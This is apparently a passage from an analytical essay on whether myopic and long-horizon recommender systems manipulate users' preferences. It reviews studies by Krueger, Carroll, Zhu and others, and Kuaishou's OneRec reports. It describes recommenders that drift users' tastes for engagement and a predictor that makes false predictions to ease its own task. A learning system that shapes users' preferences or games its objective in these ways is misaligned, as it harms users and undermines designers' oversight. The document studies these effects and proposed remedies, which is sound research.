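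With other numbers, a single value of γ might protect both users. If the disillusioned reader clicked on only 10 per cent of news and never on clickbait, then clickbait would stop increasing the site's discounted reward at γ = 0.4, and any value between 0.4 and 0.55 would protect both. Even with the original numbers, a cut-off at exactly two steps protects both users if the site makes a new plan at every visit. But to find a safe horizon, engineers would need to know how much reward each kind of influence brings and how soon. Another kind of influence that was rewarded at that horizon would make it unsafe. So no horizon is safe in general, though one may be safe for a particular site.

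YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, according to Carroll, Foote and colleagues, who cite a 2019 talk by Minmin Chen about reinforcement learning at the company. They add that YouTube successfully tested the idea that clickbait harms long-term engagement.

They also warn that the same change could create an incentive to encourage addiction. A system with a longer horizon might discover a strategy that builds a habit over many visits, which a system with a horizon of one has no way to do. They present this as hypothetical, and say it remains an open question whether real recommenders that use reinforcement learning have found such harmful strategies. YouTube's result is therefore evidence about clickbait, and doesn't rule out a new problem elsewhere.

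### When people engage with things they don't value

A one-step objective can also serve people badly without changing them. People sometimes spend longer on a site than they wanted to, and a site that measures success by minutes spent will count the extra time as success. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) generalises a model of this conflict between what people want and what they do, proposed by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan.

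In the newer model, the user's deliberate side, "system 2", decides whether to engage with an item, and her impulsive side, "system 1", determines how long she stays. In Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's version, she has a fixed chance α of stopping after each unit of time, so she stays 1/α units on average. Her benefit from the item, r, is a separate quantity, so an item with a small r can still have a long expected stay.

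One of Shirali's examples is a person who wants calm music while she works but is also a fan of a distracting singer. Suppose she listens for 60 minutes on average when the site starts with the singer, and 30 minutes when it starts with calm music. While working, she values a session with the singer at 2 and a calm one at 5. If she accepts whatever the site plays, a one-step system that maximises listening time plays the singer. A longer horizon doesn't help if she keeps coming back, because her sessions still average twice as long when they start with the singer.

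She can change the site's choice by sometimes refusing to listen to the singer. If she always accepts calm music and accepts the singer with probability f, the expected listening time is 30 minutes for calm music and 60f minutes for the singer. Calm music has the higher expected time if f is below one half. In general, f must be below the ratio of the shorter expected stay to the longer, where each is her expected stay once she accepts.

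But each time she refuses, she gives up a session that has some value to her, even if it's distracting. Refusing also takes time to work, because other users really do want the singer and the site can't at first distinguish her from them. Suppose, as a simplification, that the site needs six refusals in a row before it switches to calm music for good. Over ten sessions, always accepting is worth 10 × 2 = 20 to her, and refusing the first six is worth 4 × 5 = 20. Refusing is therefore better for her only if she looks more than ten sessions ahead.

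Shirali proves that such a critical horizon exists in the model for each type of user. Users who look far enough ahead can steer the algorithm towards what they value, and the rest end up serving its objective. This horizon is the user's, so shortening the system's horizon to one step doesn't make users look further ahead. A low-effort way to signal disinterest, such as an extra click on a button that does nothing else, can greatly reduce how far ahead they have to look.

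In this model, the user's interests stay fixed throughout a session, so the singer's music doesn't shift her preferences. It is less clear whether the site influences her at all. If she was already craving the singer, the site only exploits that craving. If the opening bars create the craving, the site's choice changes her state, and that change affects her listening time within the same step, as with the misleading headline.

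Carroll, Foote and colleagues think that temporary states such as hunger or boredom generally shouldn't count as changes in what a person wants from a system. But they point out that methods that learn from behaviour tend to confuse such states with preferences, and so may infer that people prefer clickbait because they click on it. A one-step recommender trained on listening time would likewise infer that the listener prefers the singer while she works.

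## Are recommenders that look myopic really myopic?

Even if a recommender maximises only the next reward, an outer loop may favour versions that get more reward by changing their users. Krueger and colleagues built two small tests and a simulated news site to find out when this happens.

### Paying now to gain later

Their reinforcement learning test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move, which it can't see. At each step it either cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on both moves:

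| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting earns the learner half a point more now, whatever it did last time, but cooperating earns it a full point more at the next step. A learner that always cooperates therefore averages 0, while one that always defects averages −½.

A learner with a discount factor of zero (γ = 0) should defect, because the extra point comes too late to count. Krueger and colleagues treat defection as passing the test. A learner that mostly cooperates fails, because it is acting on an incentive it should ignore.

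Cooperating in this sense isn't necessarily good for users. Converting Bob to conspiracy theories and showing a reader ordinary news in place of clickbait both count as cooperating, because each brings a loss at first and a larger gain later.

The basic learner has one adjustable number, which sets its probability of defecting. It learns with REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that makes well-rewarded moves more likely. With γ = 0, it passed the test almost every time.

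### Why selection favours cooperators

Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called *population-based training* (PBT), which trains many learners at once, each in its own copy of the game. At the end of each *interval* (a set number of steps), PBT ranks the learners by performance and overwrites the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth. It also makes small random changes to settings such as how quickly they learn. Here, performance was the reward at the last step of the interval.

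With PBT, large populations often ended up cooperating, although every learner still had γ = 0 and the rewards were the same as before.

A calculation that isn't in the paper shows why. If a learner cooperates at random with a fixed probability c, its average reward is (c − 1)/2. A learner that cooperates 80 per cent of the time averages −0.1, and one that cooperates 20 per cent of the time averages −0.4, so PBT will tend to replace the second with a copy of the first. Each learner's own training pushes it towards defecting, but PBT keeps replacing the learners that defect most.

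Failures were more common with larger populations, which are more likely to include a few unusually cooperative learners for PBT to copy. By a rough calculation from the paper's random starting values, the most cooperative of 10 learners typically starts out cooperating about 82 per cent of the time, and the most cooperative of 1,000 about 96 per cent. Shorter intervals between rounds of copying also made failures more common, because PBT copied more often and the learners had less time to learn to defect.

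Some populations failed even with an interval of one step, when PBT's horizon is no longer than the learners'. Krueger and colleagues explain this with an example in which one of five cooperating learners switches to defecting and earns ½, so PBT copies it over another. At the next step the copy also earns ½, but the original has now defected twice in a row and earns −½.

The paper ends its example there and claims that the cycle repeats. But if we continue with the same rules, both defectors soon earn −½ at each step while the cooperators earn 0. PBT replaces the defectors one at a time, and five steps after the first defection all five learners cooperate again.

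This happens because a learner that is cooperating now has probably just cooperated, so it starts from a better position. PBT attributes the reward from that earlier move to the learner's current settings. In this simplified version, an interval of one step can preserve cooperation but can't start it, because a lone cooperator among defectors earns −1 at its first step and PBT overwrites it. With an interval of two steps, the lone cooperator earns 0 at the second step, so PBT copies it.

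The team also tried REINFORCE as the outer loop in place of PBT, with the total reward over the interval as its objective. The learners then cooperated only when the interval was longer than one step, so REINFORCE can also make myopic learners act on long-term incentives. But PBT is an unusually strong outer loop, because it directly selects the learners' trained parameters many times during a single training run. Most automatic tuning methods only choose settings such as the learning rate.

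### A predictor that makes its own task easier

The other test has no moves or discount factor, which makes it closer to a click predictor. At each step the learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, and its loss is the squared error. The best prediction is zero for both. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero at the next step and therefore easy to predict.

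Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. A learner that predicts zero for both has an average loss of 2. If it predicts just over 0.5 for one of them, its average error on that number rises by 0.25, but its error on the other falls to zero, so its average loss falls to 1.25. This is a very simple version of the strategy Russell worried about.

Ordinary training doesn't find the strategy, because a higher prediction only increases the current loss. When Krueger and colleagues added population-based training (PBT) and scored learners by their loss at the last step of the interval, learners in large populations often made the false prediction.

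### A myopic learner that fails without an outer loop

Krueger and colleagues also found a learner with no outer loop that could still fail the prisoner's dilemma test. It used Q-learning with γ = 0, so it estimated the value of each move as the average reward it had received for that move. It usually chose the move with the higher estimate, but one time in ten it chose at random.

If the previous move were equally likely to be a defection or a cooperation, defecting would earn 0 on average and cooperating would earn −½, so the learner would soon learn to defect. But it tends to repeat its moves, so most of its defections follow defections and earn −½, while most of its cooperations follow cooperations and earn 0. This can bring its estimates of the two moves' payoffs close together.

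In three of the five runs the paper describes in most detail, the learner kept cooperating about 80 to 90 per cent of the time. Of the full set of 30 runs, 10 failed. In those 10, the estimates for cooperating and defecting both stayed near −0.07, and the cooperation persisted in runs of 50,000 steps. In the other 20, the learner settled on defecting, with estimates of about −0.45 for defecting and −0.92 for cooperating.

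The failed runs follow a cycle. The illustrative numbers below use the paper's rewards and start after 860 cooperations and 140 defections.

| What happens | Estimate for cooperating | Estimate for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | −0.0700 | −0.0700 |
| A random defection earns ½ | −0.0700 | −0.0660 |
| The learner now prefers to defect, and earns −½ | −0.0700 | −0.0690 |
| It defects again and earns −½ | −0.0700 | −0.0720 |
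| It returns to cooperating and earns −1 | −0.0711 | −0.0720 |
| It cooperates 19 more times and earns 0 each time | −0.0695 | −0.0720 |

The learner defects at random about once in 20 steps. This defection usually follows a cooperation, so it earns ½ and makes defecting look better. The learner then defects on purpose, but each further defection earns −½, and cooperating looks better again after one or two of them.

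A short calculation is consistent with this account. Let d be the share of moves that are defections, and k the share of steps at which the learner switches from cooperating to defecting. In the long run it switches back equally often. The average reward is then −k/(1 − d) for cooperating and k/d − ½ for defecting. These are equal when k = d(1 − d)/2, and both are then −d/2. An estimate of −0.07 therefore implies that 14 per cent of moves are defections, which matches the 80 to 90 per cent cooperation in the failed runs.

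However, the result is fragile. Krueger and colleagues had to give the learner a false record of earning −½ for a defection and start the game as though it had just cooperated. Without a start like this, it always learned to defect. The failure also depends on the learner not receiving its previous move as an input. If it did, it could compare the two moves from the same starting point and would learn that defecting always earns half a point more.

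Recommenders have a similar limitation, because a click log doesn't fully reveal a user's state. A myopic system could attribute a click to tonight's story when the click was really due to the stories it showed last week.

### Faster drift on a simulated news site

The news simulation has ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step one user visits, and the more loyal types visit more often. A small neural network predicts which article she will click and puts one article at the top. Her type then becomes slightly more interested in that article's topic, and its loyalty to the site changes depending on how much it likes the article.

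A recommender on this site can become more accurate by learning what each type of user likes, but also by narrowing users' interests or driving away the types that are hard to predict.

Krueger and colleagues trained 20 recommenders at a time, each on its own copy of the site. In one condition, the recommenders learned separately. In the other, PBT compared their accuracy every ten steps and replaced the worst with copies of the best, but didn't tune any settings. The team ran 20 trials of each condition with matching random numbers.

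Accuracy improved faster with PBT. The mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and by the end their interests had moved further from where they started. Within a few hundred steps, the visitors to a site were typically all of one type.

Some of the extra drift could be a side effect of better prediction, since an accurate recommender ranks people's favourite topics first more often. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared recommenders at the same level of accuracy. PBT was associated with less drift than separate training below 60 per cent accuracy, and with more drift above it. They take this as a sign that only fairly strong recommenders can act on the incentive. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the incentive, because drift also makes users easier to predict and so raises accuracy.

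The simulation was built so that recommendations always change users' interests, and these interests drifted even without population-based training (PBT). The main result is that PBT, an outer training loop, made the drift worse without changing the network's objective. This happened only when the site began with a roughly even mix of users and their loyalty changed faster than their interests.

### Moving learners between environments

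Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called *context swapping*. With 100 learners and 100 copies of the environment, for example, each learner makes one move, collects its reward and goes on to the next copy. A learner that cooperates gives up half a point, and the benefit goes to the next learner to use that copy. Cooperating therefore helps a rival and no longer improves the learner's own ranking.

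This works only if the number of copies is larger than the interval between PBT's rankings, so that no learner returns to the same copy before the next ranking. The copies also mustn't affect one another.

In both tests, context swapping brought the failure rate close to that of learners without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of ten with an interval of one step, where learners still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. In every run, context swapping also stopped the Q-learner from settling on cooperation.

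On the news site, it didn't help. With PBT, it made no significant difference to how fast or how far users drifted, and without PBT it mainly slowed learning. The team thinks the method is unsuitable there because the copies of the site grow apart. After a few hundred steps, one copy might have mostly sports fans and another mostly people who follow politics, so a recommender that moves between them can't learn either audience well. Real groups of users differ too, so this is a serious limitation. (Farquhar and colleagues later tested path-specific objectives in the same simulation.)

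### One-step choices based on long-term results

Engineers can also lengthen a recommender's horizon by changing what it predicts. In an appendix, Carroll, Foote and colleagues give the example of YouTube, which in 2016 chose videos to maximise session watch time, the total time a user spends watching in one visit. Such a system picks one video at a time and doesn't plan a sequence, but the number it predicts depends on what the user and the system do for the rest of the visit.

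Regular retraining can turn a recommender that looks myopic into a long-horizon one. Suppose a system predicts the long-term result of showing each item, then shows the item with the highest prediction. The company runs the system, retrains the predictor on the results and runs it again. Retraining estimates how well the current policy, the system's rule for choosing items, does over the long term. Choosing the item with the highest prediction then improves on that policy. Alternating these two steps is called *policy iteration*, a standard method for finding the best long-term policy. If the predictions are accurate enough, the system ends up with the same policy as a long-horizon recommender.

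To illustrate this with Bob's payoffs, suppose each visit consists of three recommendations and the site predicts the total reward for the visit. The site begins by leaving everyone alone, but it occasionally recommends at random, and some visitors already believe in conspiracy theories when they arrive, so it has data on every case.

| Predicted total for the visit | Leave natural Bob alone | Show natural Bob a conspiracy theory | Leave influenced Bob alone | Show influenced Bob a conspiracy theory |
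|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 30 | −190 | −80 | 10 |
| Second model | 30 | 100 | −80 | 300 |

The first model learns from a site that leaves Bob alone after any random recommendation, so converting him looks very bad. But the site using this model does start to show conspiracy theories to people who already believe them. This changes the data for the second model, because anyone who becomes a believer now gets more conspiracy theories and enjoys them. Converting natural Bob is now worth 100, and the site begins to do it, even though it has only ever picked the item with the highest score.

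Retraining alone doesn't have this effect. If the site predicted only the immediate reward, it would continue to leave natural Bob alone, however often it was retrained. The effect depends on how much future reward the system's prediction includes.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues conclude that the effective horizon of a regularly retrained recommender may be as long as the longest horizon in the metrics it optimises. They add that long-term results are hard to predict, that users and content keep changing, and that real systems also filter and reorder their recommendations. Nobody has yet studied how much these complications weaken the effect in practice.

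The reward itself can also include a prediction of long-term value. In the earlier example, one sensational story would change the news reader's preferences from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.3, 0.9). A dry story earns 0.8 today and a sensational one 0.2. If the reward also includes her predicted engagement over the next ten visits, the dry story scores 0.8 + 8 = 8.8 and the sensational one 0.2 + 9 = 9.2, so even a system with γ = 0 shows her the sensational story. If the prediction covers only five visits, the dry story scores 4.8 and the sensational one 4.7, so the system shows her the dry story.

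This works only if the prediction reflects how the story changes her. A cruder proxy might give extra weight to comments because people who comment tend to come back. It would then favour stories that attract comments, whether or not those stories make people come back.

### A/B tests and tuning

In an A/B test, a company gives different versions of a recommender to randomly chosen groups of users and compares the results. Carroll, Chan and colleagues argue that training, retraining and tuning might together push systems with short-term objectives towards the long-term manipulative strategies that are most profitable. They don't measure whether this happens.

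Tuning could have this effect without anyone intending it. Suppose a site's ranking formula gives a small bonus to sensational stories. Engineers try three sizes of bonus for a month and keep the one with the most return visits. If the largest bonus gives readers a taste for sensation, and this brings them back more often, the engineers will keep that bonus and start the next month's test from there, while the model still predicts only the next click.

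An A/B test on retention resembles PBT without context swapping, because each version keeps its own users and benefits from any changes it has made to them. The company could reassign users to a different version every day, but then it couldn't tell which version had brought them back.

However, the selection is probably much weaker than in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. A company might compare a few versions over several weeks, while PBT on the simulated news site replaced a fifth of the recommenders every ten steps. The test's length also acts as a horizon. A one-week test can't reward a version for a change in taste that takes a month to pay off, although it can reward a version that gets people to open the app more often within that week.

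### The horizons of deployed recommenders

Outsiders can rarely see how a company selects its models, but researchers at some companies have described their objectives. Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2024), all then at Google Research, wrote in *Recommender Ecosystems* that most recommender research and practice focused on myopic recommendations to individual users. They saw this focus as a problem.

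In one example, a site has eight users and two creators, and a creator who attracts fewer than four users leaves. A myopic site matches each user with the creator that user prefers, which gives one creator five users and the other three. The second creator leaves, and her three users are left with the creator they like less. A site that planned ahead would keep her by sending her a fourth user who likes both creators almost equally. Companies can therefore have good reasons to make their recommenders plan further ahead that are unrelated to changing users' tastes.

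Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, has published a more detailed account of its recommender, OneRec. It is a *generative recommender*, which means it recommends a video by generating the video's three-token code, much as a language model generates text. It first learns to predict which videos people will see, and then engineers tune it by reinforcement learning.

OneRec uses reinforcement learning with a horizon of one step, although reinforcement learning often implies a longer one. According to the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), the model generates 512 videos for each user in a small sample. A second model, trained on clicks, likes, viewing and other responses, scores each video. OneRec then becomes more likely to generate videos that score above the average for that user. Each score is for a single video, and the objective doesn't add up later rewards.

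OneRec's input can include up to 100,000 videos from a user's history. This history helps the system estimate what the user likes now, but it doesn't reward the system for what they will like later.

Kuaishou's engineers can add other rewards to the preference score for business needs, such as promoting new videos. They could add a prediction of long-term value in the same way, and the system would still look myopic.

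The second version of OneRec replaced the score with a reward based on how long the user actually played each video. The system compares that time with how long she played past videos of similar length. A video she played for longer than 90 per cent of them gets a reward of 0.9. The system treats the top quarter of videos in each training batch as successes and any that users explicitly disliked as failures, and it ignores the rest.

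This is also a one-step reward, covering a single video, but Kuaishou's engineers chose it with results at least a week ahead in mind. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes playing time as their most plentiful signal and as closely correlated with their most important metrics, which include total time in the app and a measure of retention over seven days. The company also used both metrics to judge the first version of OneRec in a one-week A/B test.

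The reward and the tests can favour different things. If a user got into the habit of playing every video for longer, an A/B test on time in the app would capture the full increase, but the reward would hardly change, because her history would gradually come to reflect the new habit.

Which reward the company keeps can also depend on whether it judges the tests by time in the app or by comments. In tests of the second version on Kuaishou's main app, the original score raised time in the app by 0.27 per cent and comments by 15.5 per cent. The playing-time reward raised time in the app by 0.30 per cent and comments by only 0.9 per cent.

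OneRec also learns from behaviour that it has helped to shape. By the time of the second report, it was serving a quarter of Kuaishou's traffic. The engineers trained one version with the playing-time reward only on responses to the older recommendation system, and another partly on responses to OneRec's own recommendations. They compared both with the first version of OneRec:

| Change on Kuaishou's main app | Older system's data only | With OneRec's own data |
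|---|---|---|
| Time in the app | +0.165% | +0.227% |
| Watch time | +1.054% | +0.648% |
| Videos viewed | −0.901% | +0.716% |
| Comments | −4.982% | +6.392% |

Kuaishou's engineers see this as evidence that the system can keep improving by learning from its users' feedback. That is plausible, since a system learns more about its recommendations from how people respond to them. But all eight metrics in the comparison measure only behaviour, so they can't rule out that OneRec had also begun to change what people liked.

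Kuaishou's reports show that a recommender "trained by reinforcement learning" can have a horizon of one video, and that a reward for one video can be a proxy for a week of use. We can't tell from these reports which horizons other platforms use.

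## How do myopic and long-horizon recommenders compare on the same simulated users?

Comparing two deployed recommenders can't isolate the effect of the horizon, because they differ in too many other ways. In a simulation, researchers can train two recommenders that differ only in their discount factor and test both on the same users. The simulations described so far mostly don't do this. Kasirzadeh and Evans trained only a planner, and Krueger and colleagues varied the outer loop on their news site.

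Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, including Stuart Russell, compared myopic and long-horizon recommenders on the same simulated users. These users become more profitable as they become more predictable, as in Russell's original worry.

### Users who choose convenient tastes

In the simulation, users' tastes and items are both directions on a circle. As in Dean and Morgenstern's model, an item's value to a user is the cosine of the angle between the item and the user's taste, which runs from 1 for a perfect match to −1 for opposites. The recommender chooses from six slates, each a mixture of content from around the circle, with most of it on one side.

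The user picks an item with a probability proportional to its share of the slate multiplied by

e^(β × value)

The number β sets how reliably she picks what she likes, and it depends on her taste. It peaks at 1 when her taste is at 80 degrees and at 4 when it is at 270 degrees. These settings imply that a user offered an even mixture of all content would get an average value of about 0.45 per choice with a taste at 80 degrees, and about 0.86 with a taste at 270 degrees. A system that maximises engagement therefore does better with users whose tastes are near 270 degrees.

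The rule for how tastes change comes from an economic theory of "chosen preferences", in which people partly choose what to like. The user first guesses what future slates will contain, exaggerating what she has just seen. If one kind of content is twice as common as another on the present slate, she expects it to be eight times as common in future. She then judges how much she would enjoy that feed with each taste she might adopt, giving her present taste 90 per cent of the weight and the new one 10 per cent. She is more likely to adopt a taste if she expects to enjoy the feed more with it. She therefore drifts towards liking whatever the feed seems to be full of, especially if that makes her choices more reliable.

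All the users start near 130 degrees (with a standard deviation of 20), about 50 degrees from the lower peak and 140 degrees from the higher one.

### The same users at two horizons

The team trained both recommenders with the same reinforcement learning algorithm and the same settings, except that γ was 0 for the myopic one and 0.99 for the long-horizon one. They then scored each on 1,000 simulated runs:

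| Total value of the items users chose | Myopic | Long-horizon |
|---|---|---|
| By their tastes at the time (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 |
| By their initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 |
| By the tastes they would have had under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 |

The team calculated all three scores for the same items, the ones a user chose under the policy. For the second score, they valued those items by the taste she started with. For the third, they used the taste she would have developed if the site had shown her random recommendations from the start.

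The long-horizon recommender got 31 per cent more engagement. But the items it led users to choose had no net value judged by their initial tastes, and negative value judged by the tastes they would have had under random recommendations. The −0.08 probably combines early gains and later losses, because content at 270 degrees is worth about −0.77 to someone whose taste is still at 130 degrees.

The myopic recommender did better on both measures, but its users' choices were still worth only about a third as much when judged by their initial tastes as when judged by their current ones. The plots of users' tastes show that the long-horizon recommender concentrated nearly everyone in one region of the circle, and that the myopic one had the same effect to a much smaller degree. Under random recommendations, tastes stayed more spread out and drifted towards the other peak.

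The paper doesn't explain in detail why the myopic recommender moves people in the same direction, but the rule for how tastes change suggests a reason. Every slate favours one kind of content. The myopic recommender picks the slate with the highest immediate reward, the user expects more of the same, and her taste moves towards it. The best slate for her new taste may then be a little further round the circle. The long-horizon recommender also counts later rewards, so it can accept poorer matches for a few steps while a user moves towards 270 degrees. The myopic one moves her there only if the best match at each step happens to lead that way.

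### Penalising shifts away from a baseline

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues propose listing some *safe shifts*, changes that designers are willing to trust, and treating large departures from them as a reason to investigate. They don't try to define a bad preference shift. They use two safe shifts: no change from the user's initial tastes, and the change she would undergo with random recommendations, which they call her *natural preference shift*.

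Ideally, the natural shift would be how a user's tastes would develop if she could see all existing content and fully control what she came to like. Nobody can collect data on such a user, so random slates are used as a substitute because no system selects their content to suit its own objective.

To measure how far a policy departs from a safe shift, they take the value of each chosen item to the user as she is, and subtract its value by her safe taste. They then subtract these distances from engagement. Write r for engagement, r₀ for value by her initial taste and rₙ for value by her natural taste. If each distance has a weight of one third, the penalised objective is

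r − ⅓(r − r₀) − ⅓(r − rₙ) = ⅓(r + r₀ + rₙ)

With these weights, penalising the shifts is equivalent to maximising the sum of the three scores. The team gave the scores equal weight and trained both recommenders again:

| Total value of the items users chose | Penalised myopic | Penalised long-horizon |
|---|---|---|
| By their tastes at the time (engagement) | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| By their initial tastes | 3.61 | 6.21 |
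| By the tastes they would have had under random recommendations | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 12.90 | 16.05 |

(The published sums differ from the totals of the separate scores by up to 0.02.)

The long-horizon recommender was worse than the myopic one without the penalty but better with it. A recommender that plans ahead can consider how today's slate will affect the gap between a user's tastes and the baseline next week, while a myopic one can only reduce today's gap. A longer horizon makes a system better at pursuing its objective, so whether it helps users depends on what that objective is.

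The sum is weak evidence that users are better off, though, because the penalised recommenders were designed to maximise it. The penalty also cut the long-horizon recommender's engagement by 30 per cent, a reduction the team describes as slight, and left it below that of the unpenalised myopic recommender.

The penalised myopic recommender, on the other hand, got more engagement than the unpenalised one (6.20 against 5.71). This can happen because maximising engagement at each step doesn't necessarily maximise the total, as with the clickbait site, so a different objective can raise the total by accident.

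Users of the penalised long-horizon recommender chose items worth 6.21 by their initial tastes but only 5.28 by their current ones. Their tastes seem to have changed while the feed remained suited to their old ones. The score based on initial tastes can therefore be high even if a user's tastes have changed. For example, a site that kept showing politics to a reader who had moved on to sport could score well on this measure.

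### Estimating tastes from slates and choices

The team trained a neural network to infer tastes from behaviour, using 7,500 simulated histories of ten steps each, and kept another 2,500 for testing. The network uses a user's past slates and choices to produce a probability for each taste she might now have. The choice rule turns these into a probability that she will pick each item on the next slate. Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit what users picked, without giving it their true tastes.

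To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the method draws a slate from that recommender and a choice from the network's predictions, adds both to the history and repeats. It averages many such runs to predict how the user's tastes will change. The penalty also requires knowing what the same user's tastes would have become with random recommendations, so a second network infers her initial tastes from her later choices, and a third predicts how they would have changed from there.

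On the test histories, the network's forecasts were nearly as good as exact calculations that used the simulation's true rules. The network also forecast the natural preference shift fairly well, but this was an easy test because in half the training data the system had shown users an even mixture of content 80 per cent of the time, much as the random recommender does. The network was somewhat worse at estimating how a particular user would have changed under a different recommender.

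The team then checked whether the learned networks could tell good policies from bad ones. They used four long-horizon recommenders, two trained on the original simulated users and two trained on the networks' imitation of them:

| Long-horizon recommender | True sum | Estimated sum |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original users, no penalty | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| Trained on the original users, with penalty | 16.05 | 14.87 |
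| Trained on the imitation, no penalty | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Trained on the imitation, with penalty | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The estimates correctly put both penalised recommenders well above the other two. The paper claims that the estimates preserve the ordering of the policies, but they reverse the top two. They are also much too high for the first recommender in the table, at 1.28 by users' initial tastes (true value −0.08) and 2.05 by their natural tastes (true value −1.09). An engineer who relied on these estimates would have concluded that the recommender's users were still choosing things their earlier selves would have liked. The table also has no myopic recommenders, so it doesn't show that the method can rank a myopic policy against a long-horizon one.

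### How much depends on the set-up?

The team deliberately built a simulation in which changing people's tastes benefits the recommender, and warns that not every real setting will be like this. If β were the same all round the circle, the long-horizon recommender would have had much less incentive to move anyone to 270 degrees. The result is therefore good evidence that a longer horizon *can* make shifts worse, but it doesn't show how often this happens. The comparison also covers only two discount factors and one group of users with similar tastes.

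The method assumes that designers know how people choose, given their tastes. When the team gave the network the wrong values of β, its estimates stayed close to those of the exact method, but larger errors made them less accurate. Such errors also made the network worse at predicting choices, which a real platform could notice. But different tastes can lead to the same choices, so a model that predicts clicks well may still be wrong about what people like. The simulated users also have to pick something from every slate, whereas real users can close the app.

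The baseline is harder to defend because random recommendations also influence users, as they did in Rossi and colleagues' news model. In this simulation, they draw users away from 130 degrees and towards 80. The two safe shifts therefore differ, and the sum rewards a recommender for staying close to both.

What counts as natural also depends on the catalogue. The simulated content is spread evenly around the circle. But if two thirds of a real site's videos were gossip, a random feed would also be two thirds gossip, and a drift towards gossip would count as safe.

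### When favourites lose clicks

Zhu and colleagues tested a wider range of algorithms, without setting out to compare horizons. They first show each simulated user every item separately and record her chance of clicking on it. The items with the highest chances are her favourites. Each algorithm then makes its recommendations, and the researchers record the click rate, C, and the share of clicks that go to favourites, F. Their *manipulation score* compares a slate with an "unbiased" ranking of the same items by the user's initial preferences, whose results are C₀ and F₀:

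score = exp[max(0, (F₀ − F)/(F₀ + F)) + max(0, (C − C₀)/(C + C₀))]

A score of 1 means the slate neither drew clicks away from favourites nor gained extra clicks. A separate measure of preference shift compares the user's ranking of her favourites before and after she uses the system. It runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (a completely different list).

The closest they come to comparing horizons is a simulation adapted from Ie and colleagues, with ten topics and up to 20 rounds. Users have limited time, and better items use up less of it. A planner estimates how many clicks it would get by staying with each topic, while an "unbiased" system always follows the user's initial interests. They trained two neural networks on equal amounts of data from these systems. Both networks predict only the next click, but one also uses the user's earlier clicks.

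| System | Click rate | Clicks on favourites | Preference shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows initial interests | 36.3% | 66.9% | 0.0024 |
| Click predictor without history | 37.3% | 52.8% | 0.0074 |
| Click predictor with history | 38.3% | 32.0% | 0.0140 |
| Planner | 38.6% | 28.0% | 0.0203 |

The planner got fewer clicks than the unbiased system for the first nine rounds and more from the tenth, and it shifted preferences more than eight times as much. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the horizon, because the unbiased system doesn't maximise clicks. An ordinary myopic recommender would adapt to users' interests as they changed.

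The two click predictors are closer to real myopic systems. The one with access to the user's history shifted preferences almost twice as much as the one without, although neither had an objective that rewarded planning.

This may be partly because it was better at imitating the planner's recommendations. In the team's other tests, algorithms generally became more manipulative by these measures as more of their training data came from a click-maximising system. A company that replaced a long-horizon recommender with a simple click predictor, but trained it on the old system's logs, might therefore keep some of the old system's influence.

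In another test, a strategy with a horizon of one slate tried every order of five items and used the one with the highest expected number of clicks. Compared with the unbiased order, it raised the click rate from 19.6 to 23.2 per cent and cut the favourites' share of clicks from 84 to 55 per cent. Its manipulation score was 1.38, while the three trained algorithms scored between 1.12 and 1.15.

A slate can have this effect through comparisons between items. In one of the paper's examples, a traveller chooses between a slow, cheap option and a fast, expensive one, say a bus and a train. By the paper's choice rule, if she considers both, she picks the train 39 per cent of the time and the bus 35 per cent. If the site adds a second bus that is slower and more expensive than the first, but still cheaper than the train, the train looks expensive beside the two buses and she picks it only 24 per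 cent of the time. The first bus's share falls only to 33 per cent, and the chance that she picks something rises slightly.

This needn't involve a preference shift, since she may feel the same about speed and price as before. Zhu and colleagues count it as manipulation because they assume that behaviour reflects a person's preferences at that moment. In the 2023 revision of their paper, manipulation requires a change in preferences that also brings the platform more revenue. This is narrower than counting every significant change, but it still covers a one-slate system that doesn't plan to change users' preferences.

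The paper's last simulation uses a model of users trained on data from NetEase's games. A reinforcement learning system that maximised clicks produced a preference shift of 0.77, and a system that always followed users' initial preferences produced a shift of 0.65. So in this model, most of the shift happens even when the recommender isn't pursuing clicks. The paper concludes from its results that real users can be manipulated, but its simulated users are networks that imitate logged behaviour, and they may respond to unfamiliar recommendations in ways that people would not.

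### Following opinions or planning for them

Control theorists have made a similar comparison for people who share a feed. *Control Strategies for Recommendation Systems in Social Networks* (Sprenger, De Pasquale and colleagues, 2024) models a recommender that shows everyone the same item, as a television news channel does. Opinions run from 0 to 1, and viewers prefer positions close to their own. Each viewer's next opinion is a weighted average of her original opinion, the current opinions in her network and the channel's position.

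At each step, the myopic version of the channel adopts the average of its viewers' present opinions, which is the best one-step choice. The long-horizon version predicts how opinions will move and steers towards the lasting state in which the channel and its viewers are closest together. It also has exact information about how the viewers influence one another, so the two versions differ in more than their horizon.

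As an example, their formulas can be applied to two viewers who don't talk to each other. One starts with an opinion of 0 and is stubborn, giving 80 per cent weight to her original opinion and 20 per cent to the channel. The other starts at 1 and is easily led, with the weights reversed. The mismatch is the sum of the squared gaps between the channel and each viewer's opinion.

| Channel | Final position | Stubborn viewer | Easily led viewer | Mismatch |
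|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the middle position | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.170 |
| Matches present opinions | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.051 |
| Plans ahead | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.038 |

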